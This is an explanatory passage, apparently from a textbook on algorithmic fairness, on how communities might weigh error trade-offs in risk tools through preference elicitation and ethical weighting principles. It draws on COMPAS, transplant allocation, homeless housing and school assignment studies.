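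Chouldechova also shows that, under a simple rule that gives flagged people a harsher penalty, the average difference in penalty between two groups is the difference in their flag rates multiplied by the extra penalty. If the false positive rates were 26% and 11%, and a flag added six months to a sentence, people in the first group who will not reoffend would serve nearly a month longer on average than their counterparts in the second. If a flag brought only a welcome offer of job training, the same difference would favour the first group.

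### Eight models and four roles

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Value Cards*, tested whether people assigned to such conflicting positions could agree on a model. In September 2020 they ran an exercise in a computer science course at Carnegie Mellon University and analysed results from 56 students in 14 teams. Each team received eight cards, each describing a model trained on data from the COMPAS investigation. The table lists the models from the lowest false positive rate to the highest. The gaps, calculated from each group's rates, are percentage-point differences between Black and White defendants.

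| Model | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate | Gap in false positive rate | Gap in false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.7% | 1.9% | 90.5% | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| 7 | 69.1% | 4.7% | 78.7% | 6.9 | 15.1 |
| 1 | 68.4% | 8.0% | 74.6% | 6.1 | 14.9 |
| 3 | 70.4% | 10.1% | 65.2% | 9.4 | 20.6 |
| 6 | 67.6% | 30.6% | 35.6% | 18.9 | 23.2 |
| 4 | 64.1% | 31.9% | 42.8% | 6.7 | 9.8 |
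| 2 | 60.0% | 45.5% | 29.8% | 7.4 | 9.2 |
| 8 | 60.0% | 53.5% | 18.0% | 19.4 | 14.6 |

Eight of the teams also received role cards, which followed Narayanan's pairing. A judge wanted high accuracy (best served by model 3), a defendant wanted few false positives (model 5), and a community member wanted few false negatives (model 8). A fairness advocate wanted low disparity, but the best model depends on which gap is measured, because model 5 has the smallest gap in false positives and model 2 has the smallest in false negatives. Some teams with roles and some without also received checklists about stakeholders and possible harms.

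Students took a quiz and individually chose a model. Each team then discussed the models over Zoom and wrote a recommendation to policymakers, or explained why it couldn't agree. Ten of the 14 teams agreed on a model. One of them gave particular weight to false positives because it started from the principle that people are innocent until proven guilty. A team that failed to agree wrote that it had no objective basis for ranking one kind of error above the other.

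Students' average quiz scores rose from 0.68 before the exercise to 0.84 a week later. Shen and colleagues also asked them which measures matter most in tuning an algorithm, and they picked an average of 2.3 measures before the exercise and 2.8 after it. Many had at first favoured the most accurate model, and one wrote that accuracy "fails to capture the nuances of societal costs".

It is hard to know how much of this came from the exercise. Every team did some version of it, so no group took the course without it, and the first quiz was about reoffending while the second was about loans. The role cards had no significant effect on how many measures students chose and a marginal effect on quiz scores. They did change the tone of some discussions. One student became defensive and said, "I'm fighting for my persona", and others couldn't imagine themselves in the role.

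The bigger limit is that students played the defendants. Nobody's liberty depended on the recommendation, and students could drop the role when the class ended, so they had little to lose by compromising. The cards also specified which measure each player should care about. A real defendant might ask why an arrest without a charge counts against them, or refuse to be scored at all, and neither objection can be expressed by choosing among the eight models. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the roles from the top down, and suggest that members of the community could write their own.

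Model 3's card was also misleading. It listed the gap in false negative rates as 9 points, but the group rates on the same card differ by nearly 21. A fairness advocate who relied on the listed gap would have thought that Model 3, the most accurate of the eight models, also had the smallest gap. Someone should check the arithmetic before a city shows its own options to the public.

### What the menu leaves out

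None of the students' eight cards offered the option of using no model. The rates on the cards imply that about 35% of the defendants reoffended, so a model that flagged nobody would have been right about 65% of them, making it more accurate than models 2, 4 and 8. It would also have had no false positives and no racial gap in either error rate, which is what the defendant wanted and much of what the fairness advocate wanted. The community member would have had good reason to reject it, since it would have missed every reoffender. But seeing it would have given a team a better idea of what the other models added.

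Having no tool differs from using a model that flags nobody, because judges and officers would still make decisions, with errors that a menu of models does not show. The city should therefore compare the models with its current practice, including that practice's error rates if anyone can measure them, and with spending the same money on something else. The notes on Narayanan's tutorial raise the possibility of using the same data to learn why some people reoffend and where help might prevent it. Green and Hu see whether to adopt such a tool as a question for democratic deliberation as much as for technical analysis. Yu and colleagues interviewed six criminal-justice experts, one of whom thought the researchers' screen might help people judge whether a model was accurate enough to use at all.

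A menu of models also depends on which outcomes are measured. Gupta and colleagues took lending rules that offered the best available combinations of accuracy and equal treatment of good borrowers, then estimated what each rule would be worth to the lender and to applicants. By that measure, many of the rules were poor choices, because other rules could have improved either the lender's benefit or fairness without reducing the other. How much the lender appeared to lose also depended on the definition of fairness. Doing the best for the worst-off group left the lender with about 98% of its maximum benefit, while removing all inequality between groups left it with less than 75%. The researchers assumed the benefits and costs, so these results show how much the choice of measure can matter, not what fairness would cost a real bank.

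In the city, every design in the first table counts arrests in the same way and sends the same people to make home visits. A resident who wants the model to ignore arrests without a charge, or wants prosecutors kept away from the scores, can't express that by choosing between A and B. The analysts could add designs with those features, but each added design or measure makes the options harder to compare. *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework for Complex Fairness Objective Landscapes* (2024) proposes calculating how strongly each pair of fairness measures conflicts, which would at least let the analysts leave out measures that rise and fall together.

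### Agreement, or a clearer disagreement

Yu's participants saw the same options but made different choices. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024) found similar variety when they used a credit-rating model to explain eight fairness measures to 18 people with no background in AI. The most common first choice, picked by seven people, was a measure that compares groups only among people who are alike in relevant ways, such as savings or employment. Nobody's first choice was the measure that requires the model to approve the same share of each group, although researchers use it more than any other.

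Luo and colleagues then formed three teams whose members had different preferences and told each team to reach a unanimous decision. All three did, but one relied mainly on majority voting. Its members dropped the less popular measures until two were left, split three to three between them, and only then argued about the reasons. Agreement reached this way depends on people being willing to give up a minority view. Someone choosing a measure for an imaginary bank may be more willing to do so than someone whose brother is on a police list.

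The ten teams that agreed in the *Value Cards* exercise had also been asked to find a common recommendation. Neither study shows what people would do if they could leave without agreeing. *Public(s)-in-the-Loop* (Shen, Cabrera and colleagues, 2020) suggests that consensus need not be the aim of such discussions, and that a city should first bring competing interests into the open. A group that feels pressure to agree may hide a conflict that will return once the tool is in use.

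*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) plots a trade-off curve for a bank's lending decisions and states that the method offers no principled way to choose a point on it. The method is useful for ruling out bad options and getting people to discuss the sacrifices that remain. In the city, the police chief and the brother of a man with a high score could both reject design E. They might still disagree about A and B, but they would know that the choice is between catching 40 more offenders and sparing 260 more people a wrong flag.

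## Eliciting how people trade one outcome against another

A resident who picks design A over design B shows that they consider a missed offender more than 6.5 times as bad as a wrong flag. In preference elicitation, a researcher shows someone pairs of options like these and infers from their choices how much weight they give to each outcome.

### What a choice reveals

Most of these methods assume that a person has a linear utility. This is a weighted sum like J, except that a higher total is better:

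u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is an outcome on a scale from 0 (bad) to 1 (good), and the weights add up to 1. If someone prefers option x to option y, then

w₁(x₁ − y₁) + w₂(x₂ − y₂) + … + wₙ(xₙ − yₙ) > 0

Any set of weights that breaks this inequality can't be theirs, so the researcher rules it out.

Suppose a resident of the city cares about two outcomes. Catching offenders has weight w, on a scale from 0 to 100 caught. Avoiding wrong flags has weight 1 − w, on a scale from 400 wrong flags to none. Before the first question, w could be anything from 0 to 1.

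| Question | Option X | Option Y | Resident picks | Possible values of w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 caught, 160 wrongly flagged | 40 caught, 80 wrongly flagged | X | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 60 caught, 240 wrongly flagged | 50 caught, 120 wrongly flagged | Y | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 60 caught, 200 wrongly flagged | 45 caught, 100 wrongly flagged | X | 0.625 to 0.75 |

In the first question, X is better by 0.2 on catching offenders and worse by 0.2 on wrong flags. Choosing X therefore means 0.2w > 0.2(1 − w), so w is above 0.5. In the second, X is better by 0.1 on catching offenders and worse by 0.3 on wrong flags, so rejecting it means w is below 0.75. The third question halves the range again.

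On these scales the cost ratio R is 4w/(1 − w), so the resident's R is between 6.7 and 12. Design A has the lowest total cost throughout that range. We can therefore identify the resident's favourite among the city's six options from three answers, although A did not appear in any of the questions.

With three outcomes, the possible weights form a triangle instead of a line, and each answer cuts off part of it. The same process works in more dimensions when there are more outcomes. A good question cuts through the middle of the remaining region. But if the resident had misread the first question, every later question would have focused on the wrong half of the range. Practical methods therefore keep some weights just past each cut, so that a slightly wrong answer doesn't rule out the person's true weights.

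Assuming linearity keeps the number of questions manageable. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) prove in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* that, without a restriction like this, the number of questions needed to find the best outcome for even two people can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. But a fixed weight cannot describe someone who accepts wrong flags up to a point and then refuses any more.

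### Choosing a patient or choosing a result

The options in a question can be individual decisions or the results of a whole system. In a decision-level question for the city, respondents would read descriptions of two people and choose which should get a visit first. In an outcome-level question, they would judge whether catching 20 more offenders is worth 80 more wrong flags.

A kidney exchange serves patients who each have a willing but incompatible donor. The patients swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most people a kidney. Several sets often tie. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used decision-level questions to elicit people's moral judgments and developed a way to break the ties using those judgments.

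They first asked 100 online workers to name four facts about a patient that a policy should consider and four that it should not. The workers most often suggested considering age (80 mentions), health habits such as diet and drug use (53) and general health (44). The researchers kept only these three, leaving out dependants, which 18 people mentioned. They acknowledge that their instructions had given age as an example.

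Another 289 people then judged all 28 pairs that can be made from eight imaginary patients. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before their diagnosis, and were either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Participants chose the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94.0% of that patient's comparisons. They chose the 70-year-old who drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission 6.4% of the time.

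The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each patient i a score pᵢ such that

chance that a participant prefers i to j = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

The favourite patient scored 1 and the same patient with skin cancer scored 0.24, so the model predicts that 81% of people would choose the healthy one. This doesn't mean people think saving the healthy patient is four times as important, because the gap in scores would be enormous even if everyone preferred the same patient only slightly. The participants had also never said whether two patients of one kind should come before three of another. Freedman and colleagues therefore used the scores only to break ties, and never to reduce the number of transplants.

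In simulations of five years of matching, the original and the adapted algorithm each found a kidney for about 62% of patients, but the adapted one matched the most favoured type of patient nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of this difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order changed the results little, so the ranking of patients mattered much more than their exact scores. The researchers call the work a proof of concept and say a real exchange would need to involve patients, donors and surgeons.

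Zilberstein and colleagues object that decision-level questions confuse means with ends. The kidney study partly supports this objection. A participant who chose a 30-year-old over a 70-year-old could not have known that the preference would mostly affect people with a hard-to-match blood type. An outcome-level question could have made this clear. American officials nevertheless used something close to the decision-level approach for lung transplants. They asked people which of two attributes, such as blood type and distance, should matter more in ranking patients, all else being equal.

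Questions about outcomes don't ask which facts about a person a policy may use. Most of the people in Freedman and colleagues' first survey did not find race an acceptable reason to put one patient before another, and many of them might still have objected if using race had saved lives. A resident of the city may want more offenders caught but refuse to let the tool count a shooting victim's injuries against them. The city should therefore ask which facts the tool must not use before it asks about trade-offs between outcomes.

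### Six outcomes for heart transplants

Zilberstein and colleagues applied the outcome-level approach to the allocation of donor hearts in the United States. They chose six outcomes with the help of clinical experts. In each question, a respondent saw two tables of results and could choose one or answer "too close to call". In one example, the tables differed in years of life gained per heart (9.7 versus 10.4) and in the other five outcomes.

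The program that chose the questions worked in two stages. For up to 30 questions, it took the weights at the centre of the range still possible and built two options that would be equally good for someone with those weights. Either answer ruled out a large part of the range. The program then switched to a slower method, which sorted a sample of options and discarded any that couldn't be the best. This second stage guarantees an estimate within a set distance of the respondent's true weights, as long as the respondent answers consistently.

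The researchers circulated the survey in academic communities, and 26 people finished it. Each answered between 17 and 74 questions, about 40 on average, and then ten more, chosen at random, to test the estimated weights. The weights predicted 75.8% of these test answers exactly, or 80.0% after leaving out the "too close to call" answers. The figure rises to 91.2% under a more lenient test, which also counts a prediction as correct when the estimated weights put the chosen option behind by no more than 0.1.

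People may have reasons that a weighted sum can't capture, so the researchers also gave three language models a respondent's earlier choices and written explanations and asked them to predict the test answers. For the 13 people who had written explanations, the linear weights predicted 82.3% of the answers correctly. The models got between 64.6% and 73.1% on their own, and at most 79.2% when they were also given the linear weights. That last gap is only four answers out of 130, and two of the three models were small, so a stronger model might do better. Still, the result suggests that the weighted sum missed little of what people had put into words.

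The researchers averaged the 26 sets of weights and trained an allocation policy to maximise the resulting utility. They trained it on records from January to March 2019 and tested it in a simulation based on records from April to December. The next table compares the policy with the current American policy, with one that gives each heart to whoever would gain the most years, and with the best result possible if every future donor and patient were known in advance.

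| Outcome | Mean weight | Current policy | Life years only | Optimised policy | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival of patients without a transplant | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, poorer communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
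| Transplant rate, patients who are hard to match | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility relative to perfect foresight | | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The weights are hard to interpret without the range of each scale. Life years ran from 5 to 22 and survival from 50% to 100%, so one extra year of life per heart was worth about as much as four percentage points of survival on the waiting list. Respondents also disagreed more than the averages show. The weights on transplants for hard-to-match patients had a standard deviation of 0.16 around a mean of 0.10, so a few respondents must have cared about these transplants a great deal.

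Life years account for about nine-tenths of the optimised policy's improvement over the current one, from 0.66 to 0.95. A policy that considers only life years scores 0.92 without using anyone's elicited weights. Weighting the other objectives as well mainly raised the transplant rate for people from poorer communities and for those who are hard to match. That may well be worth having, but it adds only 0.03 to the score.

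The scores also depend on where each scale begins. If the survival scale started at 0% instead of 50%, and each percentage point kept the same weight, every policy would gain 0.28 points of utility. Nobody's preferences between policies would change, but the current policy's score would rise from 0.66 to 0.79. Comparing the policies outcome by outcome is therefore safer than saying that the current one achieves two-thirds of what people want.

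These results also do not show what the people most affected want, because the survey did not set out to sample patients, donor families or surgeons. Fourteen of the 26 respondents had doctorates, and 15 lived in the American Northeast. Another 22 people quit after an average of about eight questions, so those who finished may be unusually comfortable with tables of numbers.

The policy has also never been used to allocate real hearts. The simulation had to estimate how long each patient would have lived with and without a transplant, because nobody can observe both. The optimised policy relies on such estimates to choose patients, so errors in them could make it look better than it is.

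### Housing policies in Los Angeles

A city can recommend a policy from a short list without knowing anyone's exact weights. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, designed a method for doing this and applied it to housing for homeless people in Los Angeles. More than 66,000 people there were homeless on any given night, and 22,769 housing units had become available over the previous year. Officials at the city's homeless services agency agreed that the existing way of matching people to housing was inadequate, partly because Black people returned to homelessness at almost twice the rate of White people.

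For each policy on the list, the method works out the worst-case regret, the most a policymaker could lose by getting that policy instead of their favourite under any of the weights still possible. It cautiously recommends the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, and picks questions to make the recommended policy's regret as small as possible.

For example, the resident's first two answers left w between 0.5 and 0.75. If the city then chose design A, the resident could lose at most 0.125 points of utility, which would happen if w were 0.5. With design B, the loss could reach 0.138, if w were 0.75. No other design has a smaller worst-case loss than A, so the method would already recommend A after two answers, and the third answer removes the remaining doubt.

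For the housing study, the researchers generated 25 policies, each a short series of yes-or-no questions that assigns people to types of housing or support. They described each policy by 17 attributes. One was the share of people expected to be housed a year later, two measured how simple the policy was, and 14 concerned fairness by race, age and gender. The estimates came from the records of 22,165 people. After a simulated policymaker answered seven questions, the method found their favourite policy if the answers were consistent, and one of their top six if the answers contained errors.

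Those policymakers were simulated, with weights drawn at random, so the study shows that the mathematics works but not whether officials could answer the questions. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) tested the method with online workers, who compared policies for prioritising Covid-19 patients.

*Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 13 policymakers who influence how Los Angeles allocates housing. The interviews suggest where the difficulties would be, although they did not test the elicitation method. The researchers showed participants two versions of a related AI tool, one that equalised the rate at which racial groups received supportive housing and one that equalised the rate at which they left homelessness. Each version would have helped about 300 more people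 leave homelessness than the historical policy did.

This was close to an outcome-level question, and the participants disagreed. One preferred equal access to housing, because a model trained on past outcomes might repeat past discrimination. Another replied, in effect, that not everyone needs supportive housing. Their disagreement was partly about facts, such as how far to trust the data, but a program that recorded only their choices would treat it as a difference in values.

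Many of the policymakers did not trust the records. They called the data "horrible" and "messy", and one said that staff tick a box when someone is housed but rarely check whether the placement was good. Every option in the elicitation study depends on estimates from such records. If the estimates are wrong, an official could state their values accurately and still get a policy they would have rejected.

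Several participants also wanted a different kind of software that would tell caseworkers which housing a client is eligible for or warn them about a missing form. Asking participants to choose between two matching policies could not have revealed this.

### When people dislike both options

In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) turn this problem into a general objection to preference elicitation. They use the example of San Francisco's school system, which in 2011 began asking families to rank schools and using an algorithm to satisfy as many of those preferences as possible. The school board hoped this would make classrooms more diverse. In 2018 it voted to replace the system because segregation had worsened and families found the process hard to navigate.

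According to Robertson and Salehi, systems like this assume that people have fixed preferences over the available options, that these preferences capture everything relevant about their needs, and that some combination of them is best for the group. They dispute all three. Parents formed their rankings by asking other parents, and the 72 elementary schools took a long time to research. A family without a car could not realistically choose a school across the city if no bus went there. A council of African American parents wanted better programmes in their own neighbourhoods, but they could not express that by ranking existing schools. Even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would still have been heavily segregated.

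In the city, a mother who wants a youth centre could spend all afternoon choosing between designs A and B, and the council could cite her answers as evidence that residents helped design the tool.

One reply is that elicitation doesn't have to start from existing options. The heart study used hypothetical results that no current policy had to match, and searched for a policy only afterwards. Robertson and Salehi themselves suggest that families could weight features such as distance or language programmes instead of ranking schools, and could help decide which groups of children get priority. This answers part of the objection, because people's weights can then lead to a new policy. But someone still has to choose the features, and people in the heart study could weight only the six outcomes they were given.

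Starting with an open question helps with that, as in the kidney study, where participants proposed the attributes themselves. Even there, the researchers dropped suggestions that few people made, which would exclude a need that matters enormously to a small group.

Another reply is that elicitation is meant to serve only one purpose. Robertson and Salehi accept that preferences are a useful signal, and that collecting them can build trust where people have fairly equal power and resources. They want public deliberation alongside elicitation, supported by better tools. In 2014, for example, San Francisco officials rejected the idea of giving local children higher priority after simulations showed that it would set back equal access. School rankings also differ from questions about policy, because a parent ranking schools is asking for a place for one child, while a resident comparing designs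 is, at least in principle, judging what would be good for the city.

These replies justify using elicitation after a community has decided what to build, but not for making that decision. Every question should also include a way to reject both options. "Too close to call" does not serve this purpose, because the program treats it as meaning that the two options are equally good. A resident who finds both unacceptable may consider them equally bad, and the weights can't distinguish the two cases.

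### Answers that change

Elicitation also assumes that a person would give the same answer on another day. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people the same questions about kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. When nearly everyone agreed on a pair of patients, individuals hardly ever changed their answer. On controversial pairs, they departed from their usual choice about 10 to 18% of the time. Few of these changes can have been misclicks, because participants in the larger of the paper's two studies had to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time.

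*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by many of the same researchers, found similar results among 404 people who completed at least three sessions of 60 comparisons. On average, participants changed their response to a repeated question 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the question involved more trade-offs. If people are about as inconsistent about hearts as about kidneys, the heart study's 75.8% is more impressive than it looks, because even a perfect model of their usual preferences would get some answers wrong.

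People were least consistent when their own estimated weights made the two patients almost equally deserving. This is a problem for elicitation because answers about nearly equal options are the most informative, so an efficient program asks for them. Someone who wavers between two such options loses little if the program picks the wrong one. But a program that treats each answer as certain may assign very high confidence to weights that another session would have changed.

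Deciding what to do is harder when someone's values really have shifted. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients over time, while others seemed to vary at random. Models trained on earlier answers also became less accurate for people whose answers were unstable. A policy should ignore changes caused by tiredness and probably take account of those that come from reflection, but it is impossible to tell which has happened from the choices alone.

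Answering questions about trade-offs sometimes changes a person's priorities. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), someone who had worked on a system for allocating resources described how participants at first wanted resources close to home. As they compared options, they began to wonder whether to consider poverty too, because it might matter to other people. By the end, many had quite different priorities. If this change counts as learning, a program that weights all of a person's answers equally mixes their considered view with one they have abandoned.

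The city could repeat a few of the early questions at the end of a session and again a week later. When someone's answers differ, an interviewer can show that person both answers and ask which one they stand by, and why. This takes longer, but it helps separate a change of mind from a lapse of attention.

### Answers meant to win

People have a reason to exaggerate when their answers affect who gets what. Several policymakers whom Johnston and colleagues interviewed suspected that this happens with the survey Los Angeles uses to assess homeless people's vulnerability. They suspected that some answers are "fluffed up", because clients may know that a higher score leads to housing and caseworkers want their clients housed.

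That survey asks about a person's own circumstances, so someone could in principle check the answers against other records, but nobody can check how much weight a person gives to an outcome. A police chief who always chooses the option that catches more offenders may sincerely believe that wrong flags hardly matter, or may be trying to offset the residents' answers.

Even someone with moderate views can gain by exaggerating them. Suppose the city averages the weights of five people, four of whom put 0.2 on avoiding wrong flags. If the fifth wants 0.4 and says so, the average is 0.24. If the fifth instead claims a weight of 1, the average rises to 0.36, which is closer to the 0.4 they want. Zilberstein and colleagues mention that a city could use a rule for combining preferences that removes this incentive.

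The experiments on kidneys and hearts can't show how common such tactics would be. Their respondents had no patient on a waiting list, and no policy depended on their answers, so the evidence for these methods comes from people with little reason to game them.

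## Deciding how much each group's objectives should count

Once the city knows how its residents weigh one outcome against another, it has to decide how much each person's preferences should count. The heart-transplant study averaged its respondents' weights. If the city did the same, a man who may go to jail would have as much influence as a neighbour who never hears of the tool.

Suppose the tool wrongly flags one man. If the police act on the flag, 10,000 residents each gain 0.001 units of welfare from feeling slightly safer, while the man loses 5. The residents gain 10 units in total, so acting on the flag is better if we simply add up the gains and losses. Philosophers have defended at least five ways of deciding who should count for more, and these lead to different conclusions about this case.

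| Basis for the weights | A leading defender | Verdict on the case |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for everyone's welfare | John Harsanyi | Act on the flag, unless doing so has wider costs |
| Size of each person's stake | T. M. Scanlon | Leave the man alone |
| Priority to the worst off | John Rawls, Derek Parfit | Depends on how well off the man is |
| Knowledge and responsibility | John Stuart Mill | Depends on whether the residents are really safer |
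| Deference to elected government | Jeremy Waldron | Whatever the council decides |

### Equal weight for everyone's welfare

The economist John Harsanyi took from Adam Smith the idea that a moral judgment is one an impartial but sympathetic observer would make. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (Harsanyi, 1977), he concludes that such an observer would maximise average welfare. One way to be impartial is to imagine having an equal chance of being any of the 10,001 people in the case. You would then expect to gain about 0.0005 units if the police acted on the flag, so you would want them to act.

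Harsanyi also proved that moral value must be a weighted sum of individual welfare if two premises hold, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. The first premise is that the value of a gamble, for a person or overall, is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The second is that one gamble is at least as good overall as another if it is at least as good for everyone, and better overall if it is also better for someone.

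Suppose an apple is worth a to Ann, a strawberry is worth s to Bob, and a coconut is worth nothing to either. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get a coconut. In another, the toss decides which of them gets the fruit they like while the other gets a coconut. Each has a 50% chance of their fruit either way, so the two lotteries are equally good for both, and by the second premise they are equally good overall. The value V of both getting their fruit must therefore equal the value of Ann alone getting hers plus the value of Bob alone getting his:

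V = wa + vs

Here w and v are the weights on Ann's and Bob's welfare. Someone who cares about equality can reject the second premise, because Ann and Bob end up equal in the first lottery however the coin lands, while in the second only one of them ever gets a coconut.

The proof doesn't show that w and v are equal, which takes a further argument, such as the one about the impartial observer. Whether they are equal matters in the city's case, because the verdict reverses if the man's welfare counts more than twice as much as a resident's. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also discuss what the philosopher John Broome calls the standard objection, that the numbers in the theorem may not measure welfare.

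Rawls objected to the whole approach. A person may sensibly accept a loss today for a larger gain tomorrow, but a city is not one person. Nobody in this case gains 10, since the man loses 5 and no resident gains more than 0.001.

One reply is that small gains can add up for individuals too. Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it is a mistake to ignore effects because they are tiny. Suppose the city makes 5,000 decisions like this one, each flagging a different person who is not among the 10,000 residents. Each resident gains 5 units in total, and each of the 5,000 people flagged loses 5. Someone who dismissed every gain of 0.001 would have rejected a policy under which twice as many people gain 5 units as lose 5. This is a good argument against ignoring small gains, but reassurance may not accumulate in this way.

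The residents' gain may also rest on a mistake. The man is harmless, so visiting him makes nobody safer. According to *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, Harsanyi thought that public decisions should follow the preferences people would have if they were well informed. Informed residents would gain nothing from this visit, so the sum would be −5. But the city can't correct individual cases this way, because it doesn't know which flags are wrong.

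Harsanyi himself defended individual rights by arguing that people should add up the effects of general rules, not of single acts. A rule that lets police trouble harmless people to reassure their neighbours may frighten everyone who could be next. If that fear harms each resident by more than 0.0005 units, the total harm of acting on the flag exceeds the benefit. Hare, in *Ethical theory and utilitarianism*, similarly argues that people should usually follow sound general principles, because they are bad at working out the best act each time. But this defence depends on who feels afraid. If the tool flags only young men from one district, most residents may be confident that it will never flag them.

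### Giving extra weight to large stakes

A plain sum already counts a loss of 5 as much as 5,000 gains of 0.001. Scanlon thinks no number of such gains would be enough to justify the loss. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he tests a principle by comparing the objections that individuals could make to it and to the alternatives. His example is a technician trapped in a television station's transmitter room, getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many people are watching, since no viewer's objection is nearly as strong as his. By the same reasoning, the police should leave the flagged man alone.

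Comparing people one at a time would also spare one man a loss of 5 by imposing a loss of 4 on each of 10,000 others. To avoid this, some philosophers add up only those claims that are strong enough compared with the strongest one. If the city set the threshold at a tenth of the largest stake, gains of 0.001 would be excluded but losses of 4 would count. Someone still has to choose the threshold, and Parfit's point about repeated small gains applies to all claims below it.

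A milder approach is to raise each stake to a power slightly above 1 before adding. With a power of 1.1, the residents' gains come to 5.0 and the man's loss to 5.9, so the police should leave him alone. The gains exceed the loss only when the power is below about 1.08, so acting on the flag is right only if large stakes get almost no extra weight.

Stakes could also determine people's chances of getting a benefit, instead of their weights. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on Broome's theory of fairness, argues that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength, which calls for some randomness in decisions. If two men want the last place on the city's job programme and one man's claim is three times as strong as the other's, he might get a 75% chance of it. The other man would still have a 25% chance, so the place may go to him even though he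 needs it less.

### Priority to the worst off

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. He argued that they would first secure equal basic liberties and then allow only economic inequalities that helped the worst off. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, replied that judging every option by its worst result leads to absurd decisions, such as turning down a much better job in another city because the plane there might crash.

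Rawls answered that he meant the rule for a society's basic institutions, not for everyday choices. Police and courts are plausibly among those institutions. DeepMind researcher Iason Gabriel argues that egalitarian norms of justice apply to AI systems used in such institutions. In his view, the systems must be publicly justifiable, support citizens' rights and produce fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst off.

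Parfit described a less absolute view, in which a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Suppose the city divides each gain or loss by the person's current level of welfare, and the residents are all at 50. Their gains then count for 10/50, or 0.2. If the flagged man is at 20, his loss counts for 5/20, or 0.25, and the police should leave him alone. If he is at 60, it counts for only 5/60, or about 0.08, and they should act, though being well off seems a poor reason for the police to bother an innocent man.

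It can also be hard to say who is worst off. A man jailed for something he didn't do is badly off, but a murder victim is worse off. Giving absolute priority to the worst off could therefore favour flagging a very large number of people if that would prevent one murder.

### Sharing out scarce help

Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, describes three principles for deciding who comes first, each based on people's welfare. Most American homelessness services favour the people in greatest need, some elite schools favour those who will end up doing best, and battlefield medics favour those whom treatment will help most. The table applies these principles to three imaginary people competing for one place on the city's job programme.

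| Person | Welfare without the place | Welfare with it | Gain | Principle that selects this person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali | 10 | 15 | 5 | Greatest need |
| Ben | 30 | 45 | 15 | Greatest gain |
| Carl | 60 | 70 | 10 | Best final outcome |

A plain sum selects Ben. Das doesn't think any of the principles is best everywhere, and gives a reason to depart from the sum even when the goal is to increase welfare. Giving organs to less sick patients might produce better results overall, but people would then fear that society could abandon them when they became very ill. Passing over Ali could create a similar fear in the city.

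Asking stakeholders who deserves help has its own dangers. In the 1960s, a committee in Seattle chose which patients would get dialysis. According to an account cited by Das, it relied heavily on social worth, judged largely by economic status. A panel of residents asked to rank Ali, Ben and Carl might judge them the same way.

Absolute priority and extra weight also have different effects when resources are scarce. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) compare absolute priority, which serves the top category first, with a system that reserves a share of places for each category. They prove that under absolute priority, the ratio between two groups' chances of getting help can become arbitrarily large as resources shrink.

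Suppose two districts, North and South, each have 500 people who want a place. North has 90 of the 100 people in the top category, and South has the other 10. The next table shows each district's chance of a place under strict ranking and under a split that gives 40% of places to the top category and 60% to everyone else.

| Places | North, strict ranking | South, strict ranking | North, fixed shares | South, fixed shares |
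|---|---|---|---|---|
| 550 | 59% | 51% | 48% | 38% |
| 100 | 18% | 2% | 12.7% | 7.3% |
| 50 | 9% | 1% | 6.3% | 3.7% |

Under strict ranking, the gap between North and South is eight percentage points whether there are 550 places or 50. But people in North are 1.2 times as likely as people in South to get one of the 550 places, and nine times as likely to get one of the 50. With fixed shares, the ratio is only 1.7 in both of the last two rows. But when there are 50 places, 30 go to people outside the top category while 80 people in it get none. Fixed shares also leave places unfilled when there are 550, because Moon and Guha's simple version doesn't reassign those that the top category can't fill.

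### Knowledge, responsibility and elections

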